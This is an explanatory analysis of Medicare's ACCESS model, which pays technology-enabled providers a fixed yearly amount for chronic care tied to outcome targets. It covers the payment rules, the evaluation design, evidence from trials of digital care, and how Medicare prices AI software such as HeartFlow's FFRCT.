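Under the ACCESS model, Medicare pays each participating organization a fixed yearly amount to manage a patient's chronic condition. The organization earns the full amount only if enough of its patients reach set health targets, which CMS calls an outcome-aligned payment. Each organization chooses its own mix of clinicians and software. CMS began testing the model on 5 July 2026 and will continue until 30 June 2036, according to its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, which contains most of the rules.

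CMS chose a fixed payment partly because software can contact a patient every day at almost no extra cost, so a fee for each contact could drive up spending. CMS also thought that its existing shared-savings programs were a poor fit for technology companies. Large insurers and groups of doctors may choose a single supplier for each condition, which shuts out its competitors, and some struggle to measure how much any one product has saved them.

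### Who can take part

In September, Carlton described paying technology companies directly as a major change for Medicare, but a company must first become a health care provider. Only organizations enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services and other outpatient care, can join ACCESS. They must also be eligible to bill Medicare as a medical practice would, so laboratories and suppliers of medical equipment don't qualify.

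Each organization must name a physician medical director who is responsible for the quality of care. Its other clinicians must enroll in Medicare individually and hold a license in each state where they practice. CMS checks the organization's owners and billing history before admitting it. An organization that wants to leave must give 180 days' notice and keep treating its ACCESS patients during that period.

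The participants include specialty practices that work mainly online, wearable device makers and app developers, according to *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026). Pharmacies can take part by working with a participant. In September, NCPA's *Enrollment Now Open for ACCESS to Pharmacy Care Program* (2026) invited community and long-term care pharmacies to join through a company called GamePlan Medical.

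CMS will accept applications until April 2033, and new groups of participants can start every quarter from January 2027.

The ACCESS billing rules may deter ordinary medical practices. Under the CMS request for applications, an organization treating a patient through ACCESS cannot bill Medicare fee-for-service for that patient, and neither can its affiliates. A practice that enrolled one of its regular patients would give up its fees for her visits in return for a few hundred dollars a year. The lawyer Gayland Hethcoat (2026) describes a narrower ban in *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, under which participants can generally still bill for unrelated services. Even under the narrower ban, ACCESS suits a separate company that adds to a patient's usual care better than it suits the patient's own doctor.

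### How a patient signs up

Suppose the company behind the blood-pressure app joins ACCESS, and the 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure wants to use the app. She has Original Medicare, so she can sign up with the company directly, without a referral.

The company must first tell the patient that ACCESS is a test and that she might not get in. It then sends an electronic query to CMS, which checks her coverage and randomly assigns some people to a control group, about one in ten in the first year. If CMS puts her in that group, she can't join ACCESS for the next 12 months but keeps all her usual Medicare benefits.

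If she is accepted, the company must confirm her diagnosis through its own assessment, a referral, or her medical or billing records. It must also get her informed consent, which she can give verbally. She may leave or switch to another company after 90 days. If the company doesn't send CMS her starting measurements within 60 days, CMS removes her from the model.

High blood pressure has a special rule because some people have high readings only in a doctor's office. The company may begin treating a patient who says she has the condition. If home readings then show that she doesn't, and she takes no blood-pressure medicine and has no other qualifying condition, she must leave the model. The company can keep up to two months' payment if it reports those readings but loses all of it if it hides them, which gives it a good reason to report them even though it would otherwise profit from keeping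 her.

CMS excludes some people for whom remote care could be unsafe or unsuitable. In the two tracks for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, the excluded groups include people with severe heart failure or advanced kidney disease, people with moderate to severe dementia, and frail people aged 81 and over. The test therefore leaves out many of the most expensive Medicare patients.

### Four tracks and their targets

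The table shows the four initial tracks and the most a participant can earn per patient each year in each track. The amounts and targets come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* and apply until the end of 2027.

| Track | Who qualifies | What the patient must achieve | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with two of these: abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, and obesity or overweight with a large waist | Blood pressure and weight targets, plus blood sugar or cholesterol targets for those with prediabetes or abnormal cholesterol | $360 | $180 |
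| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or disease caused by narrowed arteries | The same blood pressure and weight targets, plus blood sugar or cholesterol targets depending on the condition | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | People with muscle, bone or joint pain that has lasted more than three months | A set improvement on a questionnaire about pain and function | $180 | None |
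| Behavioral health | People with depression or anxiety | A set fall in symptom scores, or scores that stay low | $180 | $90 |

One payment covers every condition the patient has within a track, and the company must treat all of them. A patient can join several tracks, with the same company or different ones, but can't be in both cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks at once.

CMS sets most targets relative to where the patient started, to keep companies from turning away people in poor health. The woman with high blood pressure meets her target if her systolic pressure, the upper number, ends below 130 or at least 15 points lower than at the start. If she begins at 160, a final reading of 145 is enough. CMS stresses that 145 is only a meaningful improvement and that the clinical goal is still to get below 130.

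She must also meet the weight target, even if she joined only because of her blood pressure. She can meet it by finishing with a body mass index below 30 and a weight no more than 5 percent above where she started, or by losing 5 percent of her weight. If her index is 33, her blood pressure falls to 125 and her weight stays the same, CMS counts her as a failure, because it gives no credit for meeting only some of the targets.

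Other targets are much easier. For a person with prediabetes, the final HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) need only be below 6.5 percent, the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A patient whose result worsens from 5.8 to 6.4 percent would still meet the target. Most people with prediabetes don't develop diabetes within a year, even without an app. For people who already have diabetes, the target is an HbA1c below 7.5 percent or a drop of one percentage point.

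In the behavioral health track, a patient who starts with a score of 10 or more on the standard depression questionnaire must improve by 5 points, and one who starts at 10 or more on the anxiety questionnaire must improve by 4. Scores that start below 10 must stay below 10. A patient with lower back pain must improve by 8 points on a 100-point disability scale. The patient may report pain up to 2 points worse on a scale of 0 to 10 and still meet the target, because CMS puts more weight on what patients can do and how much pain limits them.

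The blood pressure figure the company reports must be an average of at least three readings from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits its results. Weight is easier to misreport, since patients may give a figure from their own bathroom scale. CMS can audit any measurement and take money back if the company can't support it.

After publishing the request for applications, CMS also loosened its rule on when final results are measured. It had planned to assess patients at the end of the 12-month care period, even if they had reached their targets earlier, to make sure the improvement lasted. Now a company can submit final results up to 90 days early in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks and up to 180 days early in the other two. The success still counts if the patient gets worse afterwards, so a patient treated for depression could count as a success after about six months and relapse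 before the year ends.

The payment formula doesn't include harms, so the company would get credit for meeting the blood pressure target even if the app's doses made the woman fall. CMS plans to look for overtreatment in claims and clinical data, and can remove companies that persist in it. That process would be slow, and an app could overtreat many patients at once.

### What the patient's doctor hears

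The company must ask the woman who her primary care doctor is and whether another clinician referred her. If she consents, it sends them her care plan and starting measurements within 10 days of beginning treatment. It sends a second update within 30 days of the end of the care period, with her results, her medicines and any recommended follow-up. If she needs more care than the company can provide and it passes her to another clinician, it must also write within 10 days of doing so.

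CMS encourages other updates but does not require them. If the company raises the dose of her blood-pressure drug in the third month, it has no duty under ACCESS to tell her doctor until the year is over. Her cardiologist might not hear at all without having made the referral, because the company must update only her primary care doctor and the referring clinician. CMS reasonably wanted to avoid sending doctors too many alerts, but other prescribers need to know about a changed dose, and CMS could easily have added it to the list of required updates.

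The duty also ends if the company can't find a secure electronic address for the doctor after a reasonable effort. Companies have 12 months from the start of the model to connect to a health information exchange, a network through which doctors can look up a patient's records. The connection should eventually help doctors who think to look there.

Doctors can bill Medicare about $30 for reviewing an update, at most once every four months for each track. This co-management payment is about $10 higher the first time if the doctor also helps the patient get set up. The doctor must write a short note about the update, recording any action such as a change of medicine. The patient pays no part of the payment.

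A doctor could earn about $100 a year this way, which is a lot compared with the $180 a company gets for a year of treating depression. This may persuade doctors to take notice. But a company that sends only the two routine updates gives the doctor only two chances to bill, so a doctor who wants the third payment has a reason to ask for more updates on the patient.

### From the yearly rate to the final payment

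The yearly rates in the table include the patient's share. Medicare pays 80 percent and the patient owes 20 percent, or $72 in the first year of the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track. A company may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone in the track. Many will probably want to, since $6 a month may deter people, but they would give up a fifth of the yearly rate.

The payment is meant to cover the company's care, including a connected blood pressure cuff if the patient needs one. For rural patients in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, CMS adds $15 in the first year toward the cost of supplying devices. Medicare pays other providers separately for medicines, laboratory tests and scans.

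Each month the company submits a claim, and CMS pays one-twelfth of Medicare's share of the yearly rate. After six months, these payments reach half of Medicare's share and stop. CMS withholds the rest until it knows the results, so the company works the second half of the year without any money from Medicare for that patient.

After the 12 months, the company has up to 60 days to report final measurements. Twice a year, CMS looks at all the company's patients whose care periods ended in the previous six months and calculates the share who met every target. Through 2027, the company earns full payment if that share is at least 50 percent. CMS has said it will raise this threshold in later years.

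If the share is below 50 percent, CMS reduces the payment in proportion. A company with a 40 percent success rate earns 40/50, or 80 percent, of the full amount. CMS can't cut the payment by more than half, but it can remove a company that does badly from the model.

A second reduction applies when too many patients get similar care elsewhere. For the woman with high blood pressure, this could be another provider's remote monitoring or a first appointment with a dietitian for the same condition, but not an ordinary visit to her doctor. At least 90 percent of patients must go the year without these duplicate services, or CMS reduces the payment in proportion, by up to 25 percent. A company that misses both thresholds takes only the larger reduction.

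If a patient joins two tracks with the same company, CMS takes 5 percent off its payment for the cheaper track while the two overlap. If a patient stays for another year, the company gets the lower rate in the table. The target for that year depends on the patient's new starting point, so the woman who got down to 145 would have to improve again, while a patient who had reached 125 would only have to stay below 130.

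CMS also usually pays the lower rate in the first year for patients who are already at target when they join. But in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, it pays the full first-year rate for such patients if another clinician referred them. In the early track, a referral for someone whose blood pressure is already under control is therefore worth an extra $180 to the company, and that patient is also among the easiest to keep at target. Hethcoat warns that dealings between participants and referring providers could fall under federal anti-kickback laws.

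### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose the app company enrolls 1,000 patients in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track on the same day, all of them at the first-year rate and none in rural areas. It waives their share of the cost, submits every monthly claim and meets the 90 percent threshold for duplicate services. Medicare's share is $288 per patient, so the company can earn at most $288,000.

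| | 550 patients meet all their targets | 400 patients meet all their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payments in the first six months | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Share of the full amount earned | 100% | 80% |
| Paid after CMS has assessed the results | $144,000 | $86,400 |
| Total from Medicare | $288,000 | $230,400 |
| Average per patient | $288 | $230.40 |

The company loses $57,600 by missing the threshold. Collecting the patients' share would have added $72,000 in either case, because CMS applies the reductions only to Medicare's part.

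A company can also lose money over duplicate care despite good clinical results. If 150 of the 1,000 patients had received duplicate services, leaving only 85 percent without them, the company with 550 successes would lose $16,000. The company with 400 would lose nothing more, because its other reduction is larger.

The 50 percent threshold is harder to meet than it sounds because patients who drop out or stop responding count as failures. If 300 of a company's 1,000 patients lose interest in the app, 500 of the remaining 700, or 71 percent, must meet all their targets. Patients who move out of the company's service area or lose their eligibility are excluded from the calculation.

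Each additional success between 250 and 500 earns the company $576, twice what Medicare pays for a patient's whole year. Below 250, an additional success earns nothing because the reduction has reached its limit, and successes above 500 also earn nothing extra. A company confident of reaching 500 therefore has no direct financial reason to work hard on its most difficult patients. CMS hopes to give it another reason by publishing each company's results, adjusted for how sick its patients are.

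### What part AI plays

ACCESS does not require AI or pay extra for it. CMS asks applicants how they use technology to deliver care, and an applicant that uses none may answer "N/A".

The rates still encourage automation, because a company can hardly make money if a clinician has to handle every routine contact. If an hour of a nurse's time costs the company $60, the $288 that Medicare pays for the woman's first year would buy less than five hours, with nothing left for the cuff, the software or the office. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, told the September audience that the rates require participants to use technology efficiently, Payerchin reported.

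CMS describes two ways of using the technology. In one, clinicians lead and use tools such as video visits, remote monitoring or AI that helps them prepare for appointments. In the other, software treats the patient directly while a clinician supervises. One of its examples is an online program for joint and muscle pain, in which AI guides the patient's exercises, a wearable device tracks them, and a licensed physical therapist oversees the care. Another is a group of providers that supervises patients' use of an FDA-cleared app for cognitive behavioral therapy.

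Sutton gave an example closer to the first kind. During a routine technology-based check of her mood and wellness between appointments, a woman in her seventies mentioned that she hadn't measured her blood pressure that day. She took a reading during the call, and the result triggered an alert to her nurses. They encouraged her to call her son, who lived nearby. They also restarted her medicine and followed up until her pressure was normal. In this account, people handled the problem after the technology detected it, which is easier to supervise than software that chooses the treatment.

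CMS doesn't say how often a clinician must check what the software does. The medical director has to help write the company's clinical policies, monitor patients' results and make sure staff follow a written safety plan. That plan must cover how the company spots problems and when it passes a patient to someone else. The company must also stay in contact with patients, but CMS requires no set kind or number of contacts beyond what is clinically appropriate. A company could therefore have a doctor approve every dose, or review a sample each month, if state law and any FDA conditions allow it.

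Participants must also follow state law, so in most states a licensed clinician would still have to approve each new dose. ACCESS would pay the same amount however long the clinician spent on the decision.

The FDA's rules apply to any software that legally counts as a medical device. Hethcoat distinguishes tools that measure patients, such as connected blood pressure cuffs and glucose monitors, from tools meant to treat them, such as an app for depression. He expects FDA oversight to matter more for treatment tools when a company makes clinical claims. The TEMPO pilot lets some ACCESS participants start before FDA authorization.

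### The launch and the 2027 additions

By mid-September CMS had accepted 160 organizations for the launch, according to Payerchin. The number of organizations is a poor guide to how many patients have joined, and Payerchin's report on the event gives no patient count. CMS was still introducing the model to the public in late November, when NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) told pharmacists that people on Medicare were getting letters about it and might ask them questions. CMS runs a public directory of participants and plans to add their results once it has them.

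On 15 September CMS announced additions to the ACCESS model for spring 2027. Vaidya describes four new tracks, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, which would double the total to eight. Payerchin reports instead that the existing behavioral health track will expand to include substance use disorders.

If addiction had its own track, a company treating someone for both depression and addiction could earn two payments, less the small discount. If addiction were added to the behavioral health track, one payment would cover both, and every company in the track would have to treat addiction as well as depression and anxiety. Some companies that now offer only an app for depression might then leave the track.

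Heart failure makes more sense as a separate track, because the current cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks exclude people with severe heart failure. A separate track might eventually also pay for AI like the heart failure agent that ARPA-H is funding, if a Medicare provider used it. In *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model*, Bowman and Silvers expect the additions to have little effect on palliative care programs, which treat many people with serious heart and lung disease. The cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks already exclude patients who receive palliative care.

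CMS is extending the payment period in its existing track for musculoskeletal pain. Companies in that track currently get one year of payment, with no further payments at a lower rate, although chronic pain often lasts much longer.

The first care periods end in July 2027, and companies have until September to report the final measurements. CMS will therefore have to set targets for the new options before it has any full-year results.

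CMS also offers help to the insurers that pledged in February to align their payments with ACCESS, and to any others that want to do the same. It provides a model contract, computer code that calculates the payment reductions, and billing codes that any insurer can use. It plans to let insurers receive patients' results through its own reporting system, as far as the law and its capacity allow. A company could then collect one set of measurements for all its patients.

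## Can ACCESS show that technology improves health and lowers costs?

ACCESS can probably show whether its payment method saves Medicare money, if enough people join, but it is much less suited to showing what AI contributes. At the CTA event, Carlton called ACCESS an early test of whether AI tools improve measurable health outcomes and "the first step towards a greater vision" of AI's role in managing the total cost of care, Fierce Healthcare reported. But CMS designed ACCESS to test a payment method, and participating companies may use as much or as little AI as they like.

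### How CMS will compare patients

According to CMS's request for applications, independent evaluators with federal funding will compare people CMS let into ACCESS with people it randomly kept out. They will look at spending, use of medical services, quality of care and patients' health. Companies must cooperate with the evaluators' surveys, interviews and site visits.

If the 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure is assigned to the control group, the company has to give her a notice, in wording that CMS requires, telling her that the assignment "is not based on anything about you or your health". The assignment applies only to that track, so she could still try to join another, such as the one for depression.

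People who sign up for a health app are probably more motivated and more comfortable with technology than other patients, so they might do better than average even if the app did nothing. Random assignment in ACCESS avoids this bias because both groups consist of people who tried to join. The results will still describe only the kind of volunteers that companies choose to recruit.

CMS assigns people when the company first checks their coverage, before it has confirmed a diagnosis. Some of the people CMS lets in will turn out to be ineligible or will change their minds. The evaluators should still count them, because they can't identify the matching people in the control group. Counting people who don't receive care dilutes the result. If 60 of every 100 people let in go on to receive care, and each of those 60 saves Medicare $100, the average saving across all 100 is $60.

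Spending will be easiest to measure, since Medicare has the bills for both groups. Blood pressure is harder because companies report readings for their own patients at the start, every quarter and at the end, but nobody does this for the control group. CMS could ask for control patients' readings through the data networks, but a reading from a doctor's office is not equivalent to an average from a home cuff. Sending the same model of cuff to a random sample of patients from both groups would give a much more reliable comparison.

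### How many patients the test needs

Medicare spends about $17,400 a year per member, according to official figures for 2025. The amount varies widely between people, because most cost little in a given year and a few have long hospital stays. This variation makes a small saving hard to detect.

Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is $30,000. If 100,000 people take part, with 90 percent admitted and 10 percent in the control group, CMS would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a saving of about $890 per person, or 5 percent of average spending. It would probably miss a much smaller saving. With a million people, the detectable saving falls to about $280. Evaluators can detect somewhat smaller savings by adjusting for what each patient cost in earlier years.

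An equal split of 100,000 people would lower the figure to about $530, but it would turn away half of those who want care. CMS chose to turn away fewer people in the first year. It may later change the ratio or drop the control group, depending on enrollment and on how well the evaluation can detect an effect. Dropping the control group early would be a mistake, because later patients, companies and software will differ from those in the first year.

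The saving also has to cover what Medicare pays for ACCESS. In the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, that is up to about $390 in a patient's first year, including the doctor's fees for reviewing updates.

CMS has not given a date for results. The first patients finish their year in July 2027, and bills take months to arrive, so by December 2028 CMS could have a full year of costs for people who joined in roughly the first 15 months. A year is a short time for preventing strokes or kidney failure. The control patients may also join after 12 months, so the difference between the groups will shrink just as long-term benefits should begin to appear. Quick savings are more likely in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which Vaidya reports CMS will add in 2027, because patients with severe lung disease are often hospitalized.

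HHS can expand ACCESS only if the CMS Office of the Actuary certifies the findings on cost and quality, according to CMS's technical answers.

### Why patients will seem to improve

Blood pressure goes up and down, and people are more likely to look for help after a high reading. Suppose the woman's average is 145, but she measures 150 in the week she joins. Her next reading will most likely be close to 145, so she will seem to have improved by about 5 points even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

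It can also earn a company money, because a fall of 15 points is enough to meet CMS's blood pressure target. Suppose about two-thirds of the woman's readings are within 8 points of her usual average. If she starts at 150, any one later reading has about an 11 percent chance of meeting the target without treatment, compared with 3 percent if she had started at 145. The target is an improvement on the 10-point fall that CMS used as an example in its request for applications, which would have given her a 27 percent chance from a starting reading of 150.

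The five-month window for submitting final results works against it. If the company took five readings about a month apart and submitted the first that met the target, an untreated patient who started at 150 would have up to a 43 percent chance of meeting it. She would still have to meet the weight target.

None of this would bias a comparison with the control group, because that group's readings also tend to fall. But it does affect what CMS pays and the success rates CMS will publish for each company, probably before the evaluation comes out. If CMS announced that 60 percent of patients had met their targets, that number wouldn't show how many would have met them without ACCESS.

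Companies can also look for patients who are likely to improve. Targets are set relative to each patient's starting blood pressure, so a patient at 170 doesn't have to get below 130. But a patient at 160 who has never taken blood-pressure medicine is much more likely to drop 15 points than one who already takes three drugs, and both have the same target.

### What a good result would say about AI

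If the evaluation finds that patients in ACCESS have lower blood pressure and fewer hospital stays than the control group, it will show the combined effect of everything those patients received. The company behind the blood-pressure app would have given its patients a cuff, reminders, a nurse to call and, in many cases, more medicine, and may have used AI to read the measurements and suggest the doses. Most of the benefit could have come from the extra medicine.

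A second random assignment would show the AI's own effect. A company could give half its patients the full service and the other half the same service with a nurse doing the AI's work, then compare health, safety and cost. Comparing companies that use a lot of AI with those that use little would not isolate this effect, because the companies would also differ in their patients, staff and conditions treated. CMS does not require a second random assignment, but a company that wanted to prove its software's value could do one with a few thousand patients.

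Drugs also make it harder to tell whether ACCESS lowers costs, because Medicare pays for them separately. A company could help a patient meet the weight target with one of the newer weight-loss drugs, where Medicare covers it, and the drug could cost many times the ACCESS payment. The company would count as a success even though Medicare's spending on that patient rose. The evaluation therefore has to include drug spending in its main measure of cost.

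### What trials of digital care have found

CMS writes that many digital programs achieve similar or better results at lower cost, and cites the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that reviews such products. The institute's conclusions are more mixed. In its 2024 review of digital tools for diabetes, users' HbA1c fell by only 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points more than with usual care. The institute concluded that most of the tools raised spending and helped patients too little to justify the increase. It was more positive about programs that adjust blood-pressure medicines, and about online physical therapy led by a therapist, which worked about as well as in-person therapy and could cost less.

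Trials show how much patients can improve without the technology. In the British HOME BP trial (McManus et al., 2021), 622 people with poorly controlled blood pressure either received usual care or used a website that tracked their home readings and prompted changes in medicine. After a year, the upper number had fallen by about 13 points in the website group and about 10 in the usual-care group. The website therefore lowered it by 3.4 points more than usual care, at a cost of about £11 per point. A company that reported only its own patients' results would have claimed the full 13 points, about four times the website's actual effect.

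A more intensive program did better. In a Minnesota trial called HYPERLINK (Margolis and colleagues, 2013), pharmacists used patients' home blood pressure readings to adjust their medicines over the phone. After 12 months, blood pressure had fallen by nearly 10 points more than with usual care. The program cost $1,511 per patient, but in a later follow-up the researchers estimated that, after that cost, it had saved about $1,900 per patient over five years by preventing heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The trial had only 450 patients, so the difference in those events could have been due to chance.

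HYPERLINK is probably the best guide to what ACCESS would have to achieve. Medicare's full rate for the first year of the early track is $360, about a quarter of what the pharmacists' program cost. If AI can do most of what the pharmacists did, ACCESS could be a very good deal. If it mainly tracks readings and sends reminders, the gain will probably be closer to the British website's.

Sandal and colleagues (2021) tested selfBACK, a back pain app that used an early form of AI to tailor weekly exercise advice. Among 461 people, 52 percent of those with the app improved by a meaningful amount within three months, compared with 39 percent of those without it. The average difference between the groups was less than one point on a 24-point disability scale. Under a payment rule like that of ACCESS, a company with these results would get credit for 52 of every 100 patients, although about 39 would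 have improved without the app.

Results for depression vary even more. Gilbody and colleagues (2015) found that two computer therapy programs added nothing to usual care among 691 patients in England, partly because few people used them much. Heinz and colleagues (2025) had better results with Therabot, a generative AI chatbot. After eight weeks, participants with depression had improved by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 4.2 points for those on a waiting list. The average person on the waiting list therefore came close to the ACCESS target, which is 5 points for people with at least moderate symptoms. Most of the participants were much younger than people on Medicare, and staff monitored the chatbot's conversations.

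The software in most of these trials was far less capable than what companies can use in 2026, so the trials are weak evidence of the most that AI can do. They are better evidence of how much a control group may improve, because that improvement doesn't depend on the software.

### The record of earlier tests

In the decade before the CMS Innovation Center existed, Medicare tried a similar approach to ACCESS, paying companies and health systems to help people with chronic illness, often through phone calls from nurses. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending, reviewed 34 of these programs in 2012. On average they had little or no effect on hospital admissions, and most did not save enough to cover their fees. Programs were more likely to reduce spending when care managers worked closely with patients' doctors and met patients in person.

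Congress hoped that the Innovation Center would find approaches that worked better, and CBO originally expected it to save $2.8 billion over its first decade. In 2023, CBO estimated that the Center had instead raised federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020, because it spent $7.9 billion on its tests and saved only $2.6 billion on care. CBO expected the Center to add another $1.3 billion between 2021 and 2030.

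CMS reported in 2021 that six of its more than 50 models had produced statistically significant savings and four had qualified for expansion. In 2025 it ended several models early and expected this to save about $750 million.

One of the four that qualified was a diabetes prevention program that coached people on diet and exercise. CMS estimated that it saved $2,650 per person over 15 months. The program opened to Medicare members nationwide in 2018, but fewer than 5,000 people had taken part by the end of 2021. Even if ACCESS succeeds, Medicare's total spending won't change much unless millions of people sign up and keep using it.

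Two decades of attempts to pay for results have had mixed success. Many practices and health systems lacked the data and staff the models required, and Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, puts much of the blame on this poor preparation. Many other people blame the design of the incentives. Shortages of data and staff may be less of a problem for ACCESS companies, many of which started out with the technology, but these companies have less experience with older patients who have several illnesses.

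ACCESS uses random assignment, whereas evaluators of most earlier models had to find similar patients elsewhere for comparison. Random assignment makes CMS more likely to learn whether ACCESS failed, which is valuable in itself after a decade in which many results were too uncertain to act on.

### Could the savings be "massive"?

Sutton, the Innovation Center's director, acknowledged to the ACCESS audience in September that technology in health care has often meant "new costs layered on top of old ones", Payerchin reported. His answer is the fixed payment, which rewards companies for keeping their own costs down.

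If a million people joined ACCESS and cost Medicare 10 percent less than before, even after counting the payments for ACCESS, Medicare would save about $1.7 billion a year. That would be the Innovation Center's greatest success by far, but the savings would equal about 0.15 percent of Medicare's annual spending. To be "massively deflationary", as Carlton hoped, technology would have to lower costs well beyond the patients in the test.

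Oz warned in September of a surge in billing, Hughes reported, and such a surge would raise costs. For instance, AI that listens to a doctor's visit can record more of the patient's problems and more of the doctor's work. Some of that is accurate information that doctors used to leave out, but the fuller record can also justify a higher fee for the same visit.

If AI used in billing raised Medicare's spending by even 0.2 percent, the extra $2.4 billion a year would more than cancel out the savings from ACCESS in the optimistic example. The ACCESS evaluation would not detect this increase, because doctors and hospitals would use the same billing software for patients in both groups. CMS would need to track it separately, for example by comparing how bills change at practices that adopt the software with how they change at similar practices that do not.

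### Complaints about low rates and fragmented care

Organizations that already manage patients' total costs doubt that the payment is large enough. NAACOS, the association of accountable care organizations, writes in *ACCESS* that complex chronic illness often needs more intensive care than the model can finance. It expects companies that try to provide this care alone to duplicate services and leave gaps, and wants them to work with its members and primary care practices. Its members would gain from such partnerships, but the cost of the HYPERLINK program suggests that the concern about the payment is reasonable.

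CMS replies that it set the rates to match the resources companies should need, given how little each extra contact costs when software handles it. The low rates help the test, since Medicare can hardly save money on a program that costs $1,500 a year unless the program quickly prevents expensive illness. But they may also keep out companies that rely more on clinicians, and CMS would then learn little about whether a more expensive service would be worth the money.

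Family doctors worry more about who is in charge of the patient. The American Academy of Family Physicians gave ACCESS "cautious support" in *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model* (2025). It asked how CMS would keep care from fragmenting, whether doctors would have to work with companies they had not chosen, and how CMS would make sure the companies' tools were safe and based on evidence.

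In response to concerns about fragmentation, CMS points to the updates that companies must send to a patient's doctor, the fee for reviewing them, and patients' freedom to keep seeing any Medicare provider. These measures give doctors information but no say over which company a patient joins or what that company does. CBO's 2012 finding suggests that this limited role matters for costs, because the programs that saved money had much closer contact with doctors than ACCESS requires.

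The reply on evidence is weaker. Companies are responsible for using devices they may legally market, and CMS monitors results and can remove companies that perform badly. In the TEMPO pilot, companies must tell patients that the FDA has not yet evaluated how well the device works for its intended use. The disclosure is honest, but patients and their doctors still have to decide whether to trust a tool before the evidence exists.

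CMS has given accountable care organizations a temporary reason to cooperate with ACCESS. In 2026 and 2027, it does not expect to count ACCESS payments when it calculates whether an organization has saved money. If an organization's patients join ACCESS and stay out of hospital, the organization can keep part of the saving, while Medicare pays the ACCESS company separately. Evaluators should subtract the organization's share from any saving they credit to ACCESS. From 2028 the payments will count, so organizations will have to decide whether the service is worth its price.

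## When will Medicare pay for AI outside ACCESS?

Medicare already pays for some AI, mostly software that analyzes medical images, under its ordinary rules, but it has no settled way of deciding what such software is worth. In September, Carlton asked what separates a cheap general app from software that is "reasonable and necessary". Her question combined whether Medicare should cover a service with how much it should pay, which Medicare law mostly treats as separate questions.

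### Cheap apps and the legal standard

Under Medicare's instructions to its contractors, a service is reasonable and necessary if it is safe and effective, is no longer experimental, and suits the patient's condition. It should also be at least as beneficial as any suitable alternative. If the doctor of the 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure wanted her to use the app that calculates doses, evidence that the app lowers blood pressure safely would count in its favor. A free chatbot that explains her readings would count against the app only if the chatbot helped her more.

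Cost plays almost no official part in coverage decisions. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that Medicare could not cover an inhaled lung drug and then limit payment to the price of a cheaper equivalent. Congress had set that drug's price by formula, so CMS has more freedom with services it prices itself. It still has to justify a low price by what the service costs to provide, and can't just point to a cheaper app.

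Carlton's distinction therefore works best if CMS applies it to what a product's maker has shown. A company with FDA authorization to calculate doses, and a trial in which patients benefited, has evidence that the maker of a general chatbot usually lacks. Giving a general model a new design and having it offer advice on salt intake doesn't provide that evidence.

The standard also excludes much preventive care, because it refers to diagnosing or treating illness. A congressional *Hearing Memorandum* (2025) explains that Congress has added many preventive services by law, including screening for breast and colorectal cancer. HHS can add some services recommended by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts. Software that looks for early disease in healthy people could fail the standard no matter how accurate it is. The November roadmap names prevention, screening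 and lifestyle coaching as uses CMS wants to pay for, but outside a payment test CMS would often have to wait for Congress to add the service or the panel to recommend it.

### How HeartFlow got a price

Software that meets the standard also needs a benefit category, a coverage decision, a billing code and a price. HeartFlow has obtained all four for its heart test, FFRCT. The software uses AI to build a three-dimensional model of a patient's arteries from a CT scan, then calculates how much each narrowing restricts blood flow. The result can spare a patient an invasive test in which a doctor threads a wire into the arteries.

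HeartFlow did not need Congress to create a benefit category for AI, because Medicare law already covers diagnostic tests in hospital outpatient departments. The regional contractors that process Medicare's bills then decided to cover HeartFlow's analysis for certain patients, such as those with chest pain whose scan shows a narrowing of uncertain importance.

The AMA maintains the list of billing codes that doctors and hospitals use. It gave the analysis temporary codes in 2018 and a permanent one, 75580, in 2024. HeartFlow had received FDA authorization in 2014, so it waited about three years for any code and nine for a permanent one, a delay that a startup with one product may not survive.

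CMS first set the price at $1,450.50 per analysis, using one of its New Technology payment groups. These are price bands for services too new to have reliable cost data, and CMS pays the midpoint of the band. In 2020 it moved the analysis to a band that paid $950.50, after hospitals' bills suggested the service cost less than CMS had assumed. Medicare's rate has recently been about $1,000, of which the patient owes roughly a fifth. The hospital receives this money and pays HeartFlow out of it.

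The blood-pressure app would fail at the first step if the company tried to sell it to Medicare directly. It is not a test, a drug or a visit, and software on a patient's own phone does not count as medical equipment. But since 2025, Medicare has paid clinicians who supply certain FDA-authorized mental health apps as part of a patient's treatment, because the law covers supplies that accompany a clinician's services. CMS could do the same for blood pressure, but the company would then depend on clinicians to supply the app and bill for it.

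### Prices built from minutes

Medicare has paid doctors from a national fee schedule since 1992, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). Each service has relative value units for the clinician's work, the practice's costs and malpractice insurance. *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, by Kent, explains that CMS adjusts these units for local costs and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. In 2027 the factor will be $32.63, so Medicare will pay about $65 for a service worth two units, before the local adjustment.

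CMS measures doctors' work largely by time and effort, and spreads the cost of equipment over the minutes it is in use. It has traditionally assumed that a typical machine runs for 75,000 minutes a year. A $20,000 machine that lasts five years then costs about 5 cents a minute, or 53 cents for a ten-minute test, before interest and maintenance. Software that cost the same and took 30 seconds would add less than 3 cents. But its maker may charge $30 per use, mainly to recover what it spent on development and trials, and the formula does not readily account for that cost.

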